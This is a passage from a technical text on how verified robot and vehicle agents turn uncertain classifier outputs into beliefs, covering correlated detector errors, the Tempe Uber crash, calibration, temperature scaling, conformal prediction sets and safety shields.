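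Suppose there is fog during a tenth of all searches. The camera misses 5% of people in clear air and 55% in fog, and the scanner misses 15% and 65%. Averaged over all searches, they still miss 10% and 20%, so a tester who measures each detector separately gets the same figures as before. But even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, they miss together in 0.9 × 5% × 15% + 0.1 × 55% × 65% = 4.25% of cases, more than twice as often as the calculation assumed. In fog, if the false alarm rates are unchanged, the probability that a person is there after two "no" answers is about 5%. The fusion program uses only the averages, so it still reports 0.3%. If the abstraction layer sends `no_human` whenever the probability is below 1%, the robot rules out a square that it should have treated as unknown.

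Adding similar detectors may achieve little, because low sun can dazzle two cameras at once and two networks trained on the same images may have the same gaps. Testers can find the problem by running both detectors on the same scenes, including foggy ones, and counting how often they fail together. A sensor that detects fog would let the program use separate error rates in fog.

### Labels that flicker

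When two labels have almost equal scores, a classifier may switch between them from one picture to the next even though the scene has not changed. Applying a threshold to a numeric reading can cause the same kind of switching. If a thruster's true pressure is close to the threshold of 1, slight variations in the readings make the satellite's belief that the thruster is broken come and go.

This would matter because Dennis and colleagues' agent treats a failure as repairable only while the thruster is on the first of its two fuel lines. One false dip below 1 makes the agent switch to the spare line, and a second makes it abort the manoeuvre, even though no line has ruptured. The proof that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position doesn't cover such a run, because it assumes that a broken thruster never leads to an abort.

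One remedy is to wait for several low readings in a row before acting. Suppose that ten readings arrive a second and that 5% of them are wrongly low, independently of each other. A rule that acts on a single low reading raises a false alarm about every two seconds. A rule that waits for three in a row raises one about every 14 minutes, but notices a real rupture a fifth of a second later. The improvement is smaller if errors persist from one reading to the next, a case covered in a later section.

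Another remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for adding and removing a belief. The engine might add `broken` when the pressure falls below 0.8, remove it when the pressure rises above 1.2, and leave it unchanged in between. The perception assumption then becomes harder to state, because at a pressure of 1 the agent may or may not believe `broken`, depending on earlier readings. The equivalent for labels is to keep the old label until a new one has led for several pictures, but this preserves wrong labels as well as right ones. Waiting also delays the update, and a car at 45 miles an hour travels about four metres in a fifth of a second.

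### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 metres from the nearest pedestrian crossing. The car did not run a verified BDI agent, but the case is useful because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct how its software had classified her from moment to moment.

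The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted where an object would go from the object's tracking history and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. "Other" objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

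| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
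| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Sensor fusion went wrong early. Radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, the software counted her as a new object with no history and therefore no speed. Each time her label changed after that, the software again treated her as an object that had just appeared, although she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build a history, the software expected her to travel along the lane like a car or bicycle. A filter that only stabilized the label might therefore have produced a consistently wrong predicted path.

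The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a path across the road from their speed, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. It was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the software first recognised an emergency. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also faulted the company's supervision and safety culture. At 0.2 seconds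 the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard when doing so would only make a collision less severe.

The Volvo also had factory emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's system drove. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. A second sensing system can add errors as well as catch them. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

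After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the revised version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

Suppose a Gwendolen agent had been driving, and a verifier had proved that it always responds when it believes an object is about to cross its path. For more than four seconds after the first detection, the agent would have had no such belief, so doing nothing would have complied with the rule. The proof could not have revealed the faults in the software that would have supplied the agent's beliefs, which mislabeled the pedestrian, dropped her history with each new label, treated unknown objects as stationary, and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

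The one-second pause is different because it was a decision rule. Checking that the car brakes as soon as it believes a collision is imminent would have revealed the violation. But AJPF's logic cannot express "as soon as", and Uber's design satisfied the weaker property that the car eventually plans to slow down. The engineers had also chosen the pause deliberately, so they had little reason to write a property that it would violate.

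Where engineers separate perception from decision also affects what verification can find. If Uber had written its path prediction as plans inside a verified agent, the model checker would have covered runs in which an object's label changes at every poll. It could have returned a run in which an object is always in view but never acquires a history, provided someone had thought to specify that such an object eventually acquires one.

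## Confidence thresholds and calibration

A classifier produces a score, but a Gwendolen agent either has a belief or lacks it. The abstraction layer usually connects the two with a threshold rule, which creates the percept for a statement when the statement's score is at least some number t. The designer chooses t, and the right choice depends on how serious an error would be and how reliable the scores are.

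### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a wheeled robot crosses a warehouse floor marked out in squares. A classifier gives each square a score for "clear" and a score for "blocked", and the two add up to 1. A false alarm, in which the robot treats a clear square as blocked, costs F. A miss, in which it treats a blocked square as clear, costs M. If p is the probability that the square is blocked, treating it as blocked costs (1 − p) × F on average, and treating it as clear costs p × M. Treating it as blocked is the cheaper choice when

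p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold for believing `blocked`. If a needless detour wastes 1 minute and a collision takes 99 minutes to repair, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. The robot should therefore enter a square only if the probability that it is clear is at least 0.99. A designer who wants the robot to stay put when its camera fails would write the rule as "believe `clear` when the score for clear is at least 0.99".

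The threshold changes if the robot can look again. Suppose another picture takes a tenth of a minute and always settles the question. The robot should then believe `clear` only if p × 99 is below 0.1, which requires a probability of about 0.999 that the square is clear. It should believe `blocked` only if (1 − p) × 1 is below 0.1, so p must be above 0.9. Between those limits the right value is "unknown". (Prediction sets, covered in the next section, are another way to represent such doubt.)

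The consequences of a mistake depend on the decision a belief is used for. One plan may use `clear` to drive into a square, while another uses it to update a floor map, where a mistake wastes a minute. No single threshold suits both plans, so the designer needs two beliefs, such as `clear_to_enter` and `clear_to_map`.

### Calibration

The cost formula needs a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

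P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Here Y is the true label, Ŷ is the label the classifier assigns, and P̂ is its confidence score. A calibrated classifier correctly labels 80% of the pictures to which it gives a score of 0.8.

Suppose that the warehouse classifier is overconfident, so that squares with a score of 0.99 for "clear" are clear only 95% of the time. The designer accepted a 1% risk of a collision and got 5%, five times as much. On the costs above, entering such a square loses 4.95 minutes on average and avoiding it loses 0.95, so the robot should take the detour. A verifier may have proved

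□ (**A** enter(X,Y) → **B** clear(X,Y))

which means that the robot enters a square only if it believes the square is clear. The proof is the same at 1% and at 5%, because no score appears anywhere in what AJPF checks.

Moving to a new site can produce an error of this size even if the classifier was calibrated in testing. Suppose 5% of squares were blocked during testing and 20% are blocked in a more cluttered warehouse, but blocked squares and clear squares each look the same as before. Before the robot looks, the odds that a square is blocked rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a square with a score of 0.99 rise by the same factor, from 1:99 to 4.75:99, so such a square is clear only 95.4% of the time.

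Repeated polling can also spoil a good calibration. Because beliefs persist, a robot that polls its camera ten times may keep `clear` even if only one picture passed the threshold. Suppose 10% of squares are blocked, a clear square passes in 90% of pictures, and a square that passes in a single picture is clear 99% of the time. A blocked square must then pass in about 8% of pictures. If the pictures err independently, a blocked square has a 57% chance of passing at least once in ten, and about 6% of the robot's `clear` beliefs will be false. Successive pictures of one square usually err together, so the real figure would be lower, but the test still has to apply the agent's rule for adding beliefs, not just score single pictures.

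### Measuring it

Engineers measure calibration on labelled pictures that they did not use for training. They sort the pictures into bins by score, then compute each bin's average score and the share of its pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average score. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it.

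The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of pictures in bin m, n is the total number of pictures, acc is the share correct and conf is the average score. Suppose the warehouse classifier gives these results on 1,000 pictures (with two labels, the winning score is never below 0.5):

| Score | Pictures | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
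|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the pictures gives an ECE of 0.055. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap, here 0.09.

Only scores at the upper end of the last bin pass a threshold of 0.99, and the ECE can be small even when the calibration error there is large. Suppose half the pictures in that bin score 0.95 and 99% of their labels are correct, while the other half score 0.99 and 95% of their labels are correct. The average score and the share correct are both 0.97, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE or the MCE. A robot with a threshold of 0.99 accepts only the second half, so 5% of the labels it accepts are wrong, five times the intended 1%.

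Rare labels cause a similar problem. If a classifier labels 50 of 10,000 pictures as "person" with an average score of 0.95, but only 60% of those 50 show a person, the gap is 0.35. This adds at most 0.35 × 50/10,000, or less than 0.2 percentage points, to the ECE. If those pictures share a bin with thousands of well-scored pictures of empty floor, the MCE may barely change either.

A more useful check for an agent is to take every test picture that would have produced a given belief and count how often that belief is true. The result is direct evidence about the perception assumption. With 1,000 accepted squares, a tester would expect about 10 false beliefs at a 1% error rate and about 50 at 5%, so a test of that size can easily distinguish the two rates.

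### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues gave the best-known early evidence that modern networks are overconfident. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-label tasks. Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks on images and documents and found ECEs typically between 4% and 10%. The worst was 16.5%, for a 110-layer network sorting small images into 100 classes.

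"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) explains overconfidence through the training loss, which penalises a network for giving the true label a low score. Once a network labels almost all its training pictures correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those pictures rose. Deeper and wider networks also had larger calibration errors, though the paper does not claim to have shown the cause.

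They recommended a simple repair called temperature scaling, which works on the network's raw outputs, or logits, before the step that turns them into scores adding up to 1:

1. Set aside some labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. Divide every logit z by one number T, the temperature, and compute the score for label k as exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest loss on those pictures.
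4. Keep that T fixed when the system is in use.

For example, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give scores of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With T = 2, the scores become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It did better on the image datasets than more flexible methods, some of which overfitted the small calibration set.

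Temperature scaling doesn't change a classifier's predicted labels, but it can greatly change an agent's beliefs. For a classifier with two labels and T = 2, a square needs an original score of about 0.9999 to reach a threshold of 0.99 after scaling. Many squares that the robot used to believe clear would fall below the threshold. This is the intended effect if the classifier was overconfident, but the robot will take more detours, and an engineer who tuned the threshold on the old scores has to retune it.

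### Newer vision models and unfamiliar pictures

The repair assumes that the calibration pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures the system processes in use, which is often false. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison that found both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

More recent work complicates both findings. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer models tended to be underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of pictures but had an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. An underconfident classifier makes the warehouse robot avoid squares that are safe to enter, which wastes time but doesn't cause collisions.

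Distribution shift generally raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which worsened the older models' overconfidence and partly cancelled the newer models' underconfidence. On new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, ECE rose by 2 to 5 percentage points for the older models and fell by 2 to 4 for the newer ones.

Temperature scaling removes that margin. Hekler and colleagues fitted it on ordinary pictures and then tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with added effects such as fog, snow and blur. Scaling raised the ECE of EVA, a newer model, by 1.8 points at the fourth of five severity levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth. The improvement under shift also disappeared when they adapted two of the newer models to skin images, where calibration again got worse as accuracy fell. They conclude that the models' robustness on ImageNet came from training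 on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from their design. Images from a robot's camera in a dusty building may, like the skin images, differ from those training pictures.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for repairs that hold up better. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with realistic shifts such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Three of their results matter for a designer of a perception system:

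- Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, whichever repair they used.
- For a single classifier, it helped to add some unrelated pictures (photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary ones) to the calibration set. The gain under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary pictures.
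- Averaging three networks improved calibration under shift. It worked best to scale each network before averaging, and without the texture pictures.

The best setting therefore depends on whether the robot will mostly meet familiar scenes, which the designer may not know. Calibration also varies between tasks for the same model. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that links images to text, with no extra training for the tasks, had an ECE between 1.6% and 9.1% across ten image datasets, with an average of 4.4%. These figures are all averages over every score, so they don't give the error rate above a threshold of 0.99.

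### Twenty squares at 0.99

Calibration at the threshold still covers only one belief at a time. Suppose the warehouse robot plans a path across twenty squares and believes each is clear because it has a calibrated score of 0.99. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty are clear is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The agent's logic doesn't account for this lower probability. A guard that requires all twenty beliefs holds when the agent has each of them, so the agent treats the path as clear.

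The path therefore carries an 18% risk, although the designer set the threshold for a risk of 1%. The probability of a clear path is 99% if the errors always occur together and 80% if no two ever do. If the scores are miscalibrated, so that each square is clear 95% of the time, the path is clear only 36% of the time if the errors are independent.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the underlying problem in 1961 with a lottery of 1,000 tickets and one winner. If it is rational to accept any statement with a probability above 0.99, it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these statements imply that no ticket wins, which contradicts the fact that one does. Kyburg denied that accepting each of several statements commits a person to accepting them all together. A BDI agent can't avoid the contradiction this way, because its guards and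 inference rules combine beliefs freely.

The search robot could have this problem. Suppose it has 200 squares to search for one person, and its fusion program starts by giving each square an equal probability of containing the person. Before the camera takes a picture, each square already has a 99.5% probability of being empty. An abstraction layer with a threshold of 0.99 would report every square as empty, and the agent would conclude that the area is empty and leave. This would still satisfy the verified property that the agent leaves only if it believes it has found the person or believes the area is empty.

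One remedy is to divide the acceptable risk among the beliefs. If the risk for a path of twenty squares must stay at 1%, each square may have a risk of 0.01/20 = 0.0005, so its threshold rises to 0.9995. This works whether or not the errors are independent, because the probability that at least one belief is false is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. However, a stricter threshold takes more testing. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.0005, a tester needs about 6,000 accepted squares without a false belief. Longer paths need stricter thresholds, and the abstraction layer may not know the length of the path when it creates the percepts.

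Alternatively, software outside the agent can estimate the probability that the whole path is clear and create one percept, `path_clear`, with its own threshold. The cost formula fits this version better when the robot is choosing between the whole path and one detour. But the software then has to model how the errors on neighbouring squares depend on each other, and testers have to calibrate its estimates for whole paths. A later section covers agent languages that keep the probabilities inside the program.

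### A planner with a calibration term

Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, try to connect calibration to a guarantee about planning. Their system stacks objects on a table in simulation. A neural network turns a camera picture into probabilities for relations such as `On(A,B)` and `Clear(A)`. The planner treats a relation as certainly true if its probability is above a threshold τ, normally 0.7, and as certainly false if it is below 1 − τ. If the probability of a relation that matters to the plan falls in between, the robot moves the camera closer or pushes an object aside to gather information, then tries again.

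Their main theorem concerns the planner's uncertainty U, which starts at U₀. It assumes that each information-gathering step removes a fixed fraction α of the uncertainty and that the network's ECE is at most ε. It concludes that U falls below 1 − τ + ε within

k* = ⌈log((1 − τ + ε) / U₀) / log(1 − α)⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Wu and Yu describe this as the first quantitative link between calibration and planning convergence, and write that poor calibration makes the planner take more steps.

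The formula has the opposite effect, because a larger ε raises the target 1 − τ + ε, which the planner then reaches sooner. With τ = 0.7, α = 0.3 and U₀ = 0.5, their measured ECE of 0.073 gives one step, but they report two, which is the answer without ε. An ECE of 0.25 would give no steps, because the starting uncertainty would already be below the target. Their proof uses only the fixed fraction α, not the ECE.

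The theorem is also a belief-level guarantee, since it concerns the uncertainty that the planner computes from the network's scores, not how often the relations are false. To bound the real error rate, the correction has to go the other way. If the scores can understate the error by up to ε, the computed uncertainty has to fall below 1 − τ − ε. With the same numbers, this takes three steps. The ECE is an average, so it doesn't bound the error at any particular score. Using the measured MCE of 0.142 instead takes four steps. The printed algorithm stops after three rounds and reserves the last for planning, so it allows only two steps.

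The assumption about α has some support. Over 20 simulated episodes, each step removed about 29% of the computed uncertainty, and this share fell slightly from step to step. But a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and these measurements don't distinguish gains in confidence from gains in accuracy.

Wu and Yu also derive a best value for τ by maximising the ratio of a fitted success-rate curve to a fitted planning-time line. They report 0.73, close to the 0.7 they used, but their formula, τ ≈ 1/b with b = 4.73, gives 0.21, and maximising the ratio directly gives about 0.37. The fitted success curve also can't exceed 89%, whereas the measured success rate peaked at 90.7% with a threshold of 0.7 and fell to 78% at 0.9. The better evidence for 0.7 is that it did best of the five thresholds they tried.

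Gathering information raised the average success rate from 86.0% to 90.7% on the three main tasks. In a separate test with household objects, it raised the rate from 78% to 88%, or five more successes in 50 trials. None of the reported comparisons changes only the calibration error, so they don't test the claimed link. Some of the baselines are also hard to interpret. In the household-object test, a classical planner with perfect perception appears twice, with success rates of 94% and 86%.

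Wu and Yu's results for separate relations show that an overall ECE is a poor guide to the reliability of a rare belief. Stacking depends on the relation `On`, which accounts for only 1,923 of 426,222 samples, less than 0.5%. At its threshold of 0.5, only 48% of the `On` relations that the network reported were true, although the overall ECE was 0.073. They chose the thresholds to maximise the F1 score, which balances false reports against missed ones but ignores how much harm each does.

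The planner also applies τ to each relation separately. The hardest stacking goal has three `On` relations, and three independent relations that each have a probability of 0.7 are all true only 34% of the time. Wu and Yu give the product rule for independent relations but call it an upper bound on the uncertainty, which isn't true in general. If twenty squares each have a 1% chance of error, the risk of at least one error is 18% when the errors are independent and 20% when they never coincide. Wu and Yu tested the whole system only in simulation, and acknowledge that their guarantees may not hold if calibration gets worse with real cameras.

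## Prediction sets as beliefs

A threshold rule is reliable only if the classifier's scores are calibrated near the threshold, and engineers often can't be sure of that. Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated scores. It uses labelled pictures to find a cutoff that the true label's score usually meets, and then keeps every label of a new picture that scores at least that high. These labels form a prediction set, which is built to contain the true label with a chosen probability. An agent can then base its beliefs on the whole set instead of the top label.

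### Building the set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the search robot's classifier gives each picture a score for "person", "debris" and "floor", and the designer accepts an error level α of 5%. The procedure has four steps:

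1. Collect 500 labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration data.
2. For each picture, compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the classifier's score for the true label. It is high when the classifier rated the true label as unlikely.
3. Sort the 500 nonconformity scores and take the one in position ⌈(500 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)⌉ = ⌈475.95⌉ = 476, counting from the smallest. Call this value q̂.
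4. For a new picture, put into the set every label that has a classifier score of at least 1 − q̂.

If q̂ is 0.88, for example, the set contains every label with a score of 0.12 or more.

Position 476 is the lowest that gives the set at least a 95% chance of containing the true label. If nothing distinguishes the new picture from the 500 calibration pictures, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places when all the scores are sorted. The set contains the true label when that score takes one of the first 476 places, which happens with probability 476/501, or 95.01%. Position 475 would give only 94.8%.

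This argument does not depend on how good the classifier is. A poor classifier produces larger sets, or sets that contain the wrong extra labels, but they still contain the true label 95% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the target. The calibration pictures have to be separate from the training pictures, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) justifies the method by assuming that the two are independent. A classifier usually does better on its training pictures than on new ones, so calibrating on the training pictures would make the sets too small.

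### What the 95% covers

For a new picture X with true label Y, a set C(X) and n calibration pictures, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 500 calibration pictures, the probability lies between 95% and 95.2%, where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. This is the long-run rate for someone who repeatedly collects 500 fresh pictures, calibrates, and tests one new picture. An engineer normally calibrates once and then uses the same q̂ for years. True coverage varies from one calibration to another with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so most robots calibrated this way would have a true coverage between 93% and 97%.

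The guarantee also assumes that the calibration pictures and the new one are exchangeable, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. This holds for independent pictures from one source, but not when the 500 calibration pictures were taken in clear air and the new one in fog.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all pictures. Suppose that 25 of the 500 calibration pictures show a person, and the classifier finds these 25 harder than all the others. Their nonconformity scores then fill positions 476 to 500, and q̂ is the lowest of them, so the set omits "person" for the other 24. The sets contain the true label for 476 of the 500 pictures, but for only one of the 25 that matter most. This is an extreme case, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score tends to cover hard groups too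 rarely and easy groups too often. They describe another score that reduces the problem. It adds up the classifier's scores from the most likely label down to the true one.

Engineers can also calibrate each class separately. For example, they can compute one q̂ from the pictures of people and use it to decide whether "person" belongs in the set. With 25 such pictures and a 5% error level, q̂ is the largest of the 25 scores. At most 5% of pictures of people will then produce a set without "person". Calibrating a class requires at least 19 pictures of it at a 5% error level, and at least 99 at 1%.

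### From a set to a belief

The abstraction layer needs a rule that turns a set of labels into percepts. Under the cautious rule, the agent believes a statement only if every label in the set implies it. "Debris" and "floor" both imply `no_human`, and "person" implies `human`. The table compares this rule, using a cut-off of 0.12, with a rule that accepts the top label if its score is at least 0.8.

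| Person | Debris | Floor | Belief from the threshold | Prediction set | Belief from the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | `human` | person | `human` |
| 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.03 | `no_human` | person, debris | neither |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | neither | debris, floor | `no_human` |

For the picture in the second row, the threshold rule sends the robot away from a square that may contain a person, while the set rule leaves the question open. In the third row, the classifier can't distinguish debris from floor, but the robot doesn't need it to. A designer could get the same beliefs from a threshold by adding the scores for "debris" and "floor" and requiring a total of 0.9. The set rule's advantage is that its cut-off comes from measured errors, while the threshold rule treats the scores as accurate.

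If the set contains the true label, every belief that the agent draws from it is true, because the true label implies it. All the beliefs from one picture are therefore true together at least 95% of the time, and the agent can combine them freely. This avoids Kyburg's lottery problem for a single set. If the search robot treats the person's position among its 200 squares as the label, every square has the same score before the robot has looked anywhere, so the set contains all 200 squares and the robot doesn't believe that any of them is empty.

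The 95% is a rate over all pictures, so a smaller share of the robot's beliefs may be true. If only 40% of pictures lead the robot to believe `no_human`, and all the errors fall among them, up to 12.5% of those beliefs could be false.

The abstraction layer has to treat an empty prediction set as unknown. With an accurate classifier, q̂ might be 0.3, so a label would need a score of at least 0.7 to be included, and the set for the picture in the third row of the table would be empty. Every label in an empty set trivially implies every statement, so a program that checked only for this implication would make the agent believe both `human` and `no_human`.

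### Shields for an agent that sees perfectly

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues apply the same rule to actions. A shield prevents an agent from taking actions that are too risky according to a model of the system. They test their approach on the TaxiNet task.

Scarbro and colleagues first build a shield for an aircraft that always knows its true state. For each state s and command a, PRISM computes a risk σ(s, a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps after the command if every later choice is as safe as possible. The shield allows the command only if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a limit that the designer sets. Earlier shields compared each command with the safest one in the same state, so they always allowed at least one, even if every command was dangerous. A fixed limit can rule out every command in a state, and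 Scarbro and colleagues call such a state "stuck".

Their main theorem is about an aircraft that follows this shield for n′ steps:

P(reaching an unsafe state) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n′

The result requires that perception is perfect, that the starting state has at least one allowed action, and that the aircraft can never reach a stuck state. The proof tracks the probability of being in a state with an allowed action and shows that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − λ of that probability.

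With λ = 0.1, the bound is 41% after 5 steps and 96% after 30. It doesn't depend on the look-ahead n, because σ is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, whereas the shield lets it take another action with risk λ at every step. Scarbro and colleagues give a small example in which an agent takes such an action at every step and reaches the bound, so no tighter general formula is possible.

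A strict λ doesn't help in the TaxiNet model. To keep the bound at 5% over 30 steps, λ must be about 0.0017. In the PRISM model that Scarbro and colleagues print, the aircraft carries out the given command with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. From the starting position, even the command to go straight has a 10% chance of turning the aircraft to one side. Once it points that way, any command has at least a 5% chance of turning it further and exceeding the heading limit. The risk at the start is therefore at least 0.5%, and a shield with λ = 0.0017 would block every command.

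The condition about stuck states is also hard to guarantee in general. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which a permitted action leads almost certainly to a stuck state, because the danger lies just beyond the number of steps the shield looks ahead. They suggest that a real system could hand control to a person when it gets stuck.

### Shielding a set of states

For an aircraft with a camera, Scarbro and colleagues replace the network's single state estimate with a prediction set of states. The shield allows a command only if it is allowed in every state in the set. In effect, the agent believes a command is safe only if it is safe in every state the agent might be in.

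The printed model shows how this can leave the aircraft stuck. The table gives the probability that each command makes an aircraft in the far-left band break a safety limit on the next step.

| Heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing left | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Straight | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Pointing right | 5% | 5% | 90% |

If the set contains only the first two headings, turning right is still allowed at λ = 0.3. If it contains all three, every command is dangerous for at least one of them, so the shield is empty. An aircraft that is actually pointing straight ahead has safe commands, but the shield excludes them because the camera image doesn't determine its heading.

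Scarbro and colleagues trained their own network on pictures from a simulated wheeled robot placed at random on a taxiway. Of 5,500 pictures, they used 60% for training, 10% for validation, and 15% each for calibration and testing. They tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, values of λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and runs of up to 30 steps, with a shield that looked 5 steps ahead. For each true state, they counted how often the test pictures produced each prediction set, and put the resulting confusion matrix (explained in a later section) into a PRISM model. PRISM then computed the probability of failing, getting stuck or completing the run for controllers that picked the worst allowed command, a random one, or the safest one.

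Higher coverage made failures rarer and stuck states more common. At 95% coverage, the aircraft got stuck fairly rarely and completed runs more often than a baseline aircraft, whose shield relied on the network's single estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed less often than the baseline but completed fewer runs, because it was very likely to get stuck. The model ends a run when the aircraft gets stuck, so part of the safety improvement at these levels comes from stopping early. At 95% coverage, the failure probability fell with few extra stops, so the shield was filtering out unsafe commands. Lowering λ also made the aircraft get stuck more often. Checking took at most about 1.5 seconds for 30 steps.

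Two details limit how much these comparisons show. The 99.5% cut-off depends on very few pictures, because it is the fourth-largest score from 825 calibration pictures. Scarbro and colleagues also report that the baseline shield left at least one command in every state. This can't be true for λ = 0.1 under the printed model, because an aircraft that is far left and pointing left has a 10% risk on the next step even if it turns right, and more risk after that. The baseline presumably used a looser limit or different dynamics.

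### The pictures the shielded aircraft meets

The coverage guarantee holds for pictures from the same distribution as the calibration pictures. A shielded aircraft sees a different mix of pictures because the shield changes its route. If the shield keeps the aircraft near the centre line, the aircraft may rarely see the views that were hard to classify. It may also spend more time in positions where the network classifies poorly.

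Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this. They want to prove local safety, meaning that an allowed command has a true risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − α. In the abstract they say the shield provides local safety, but in the body of the paper they say the proof would need calibration data from the shielded aircraft's own runs. They suggest calibrating, running the shielded aircraft to collect new pictures, recalibrating on those, and repeating. They leave this for future work, along with any bound on the risk over a whole run.

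Three of their claims survive the mismatch:

- Whenever the set contains the true state, any command that the shield allows is also allowed for that state. This is a matter of logic and holds for every picture.
- The theorem about perfect perception still holds, although it doesn't apply to the aircraft with a camera.
- The PRISM results show what would happen if, in each state, the network produced each prediction set as often as it did on the test pictures.

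Even local safety would be a modest guarantee, because σ assumes perfect perception after the current step.

Repeated recalibration might never settle, since each new cut-off changes the aircraft's path again. Research on robots that move among other agents addresses the same problem. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a controller that becomes more cautious changes the behaviour of those around it, so the data that justified its caution are no longer valid. It looks for a safety margin that stays valid for the behaviour the margin produces. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an allowance to the margin at each update, in proportion to how much the controller has changed. This method works best when small changes in the controller have small effects, which is harder to ensure when an agent switches between a few discrete commands.

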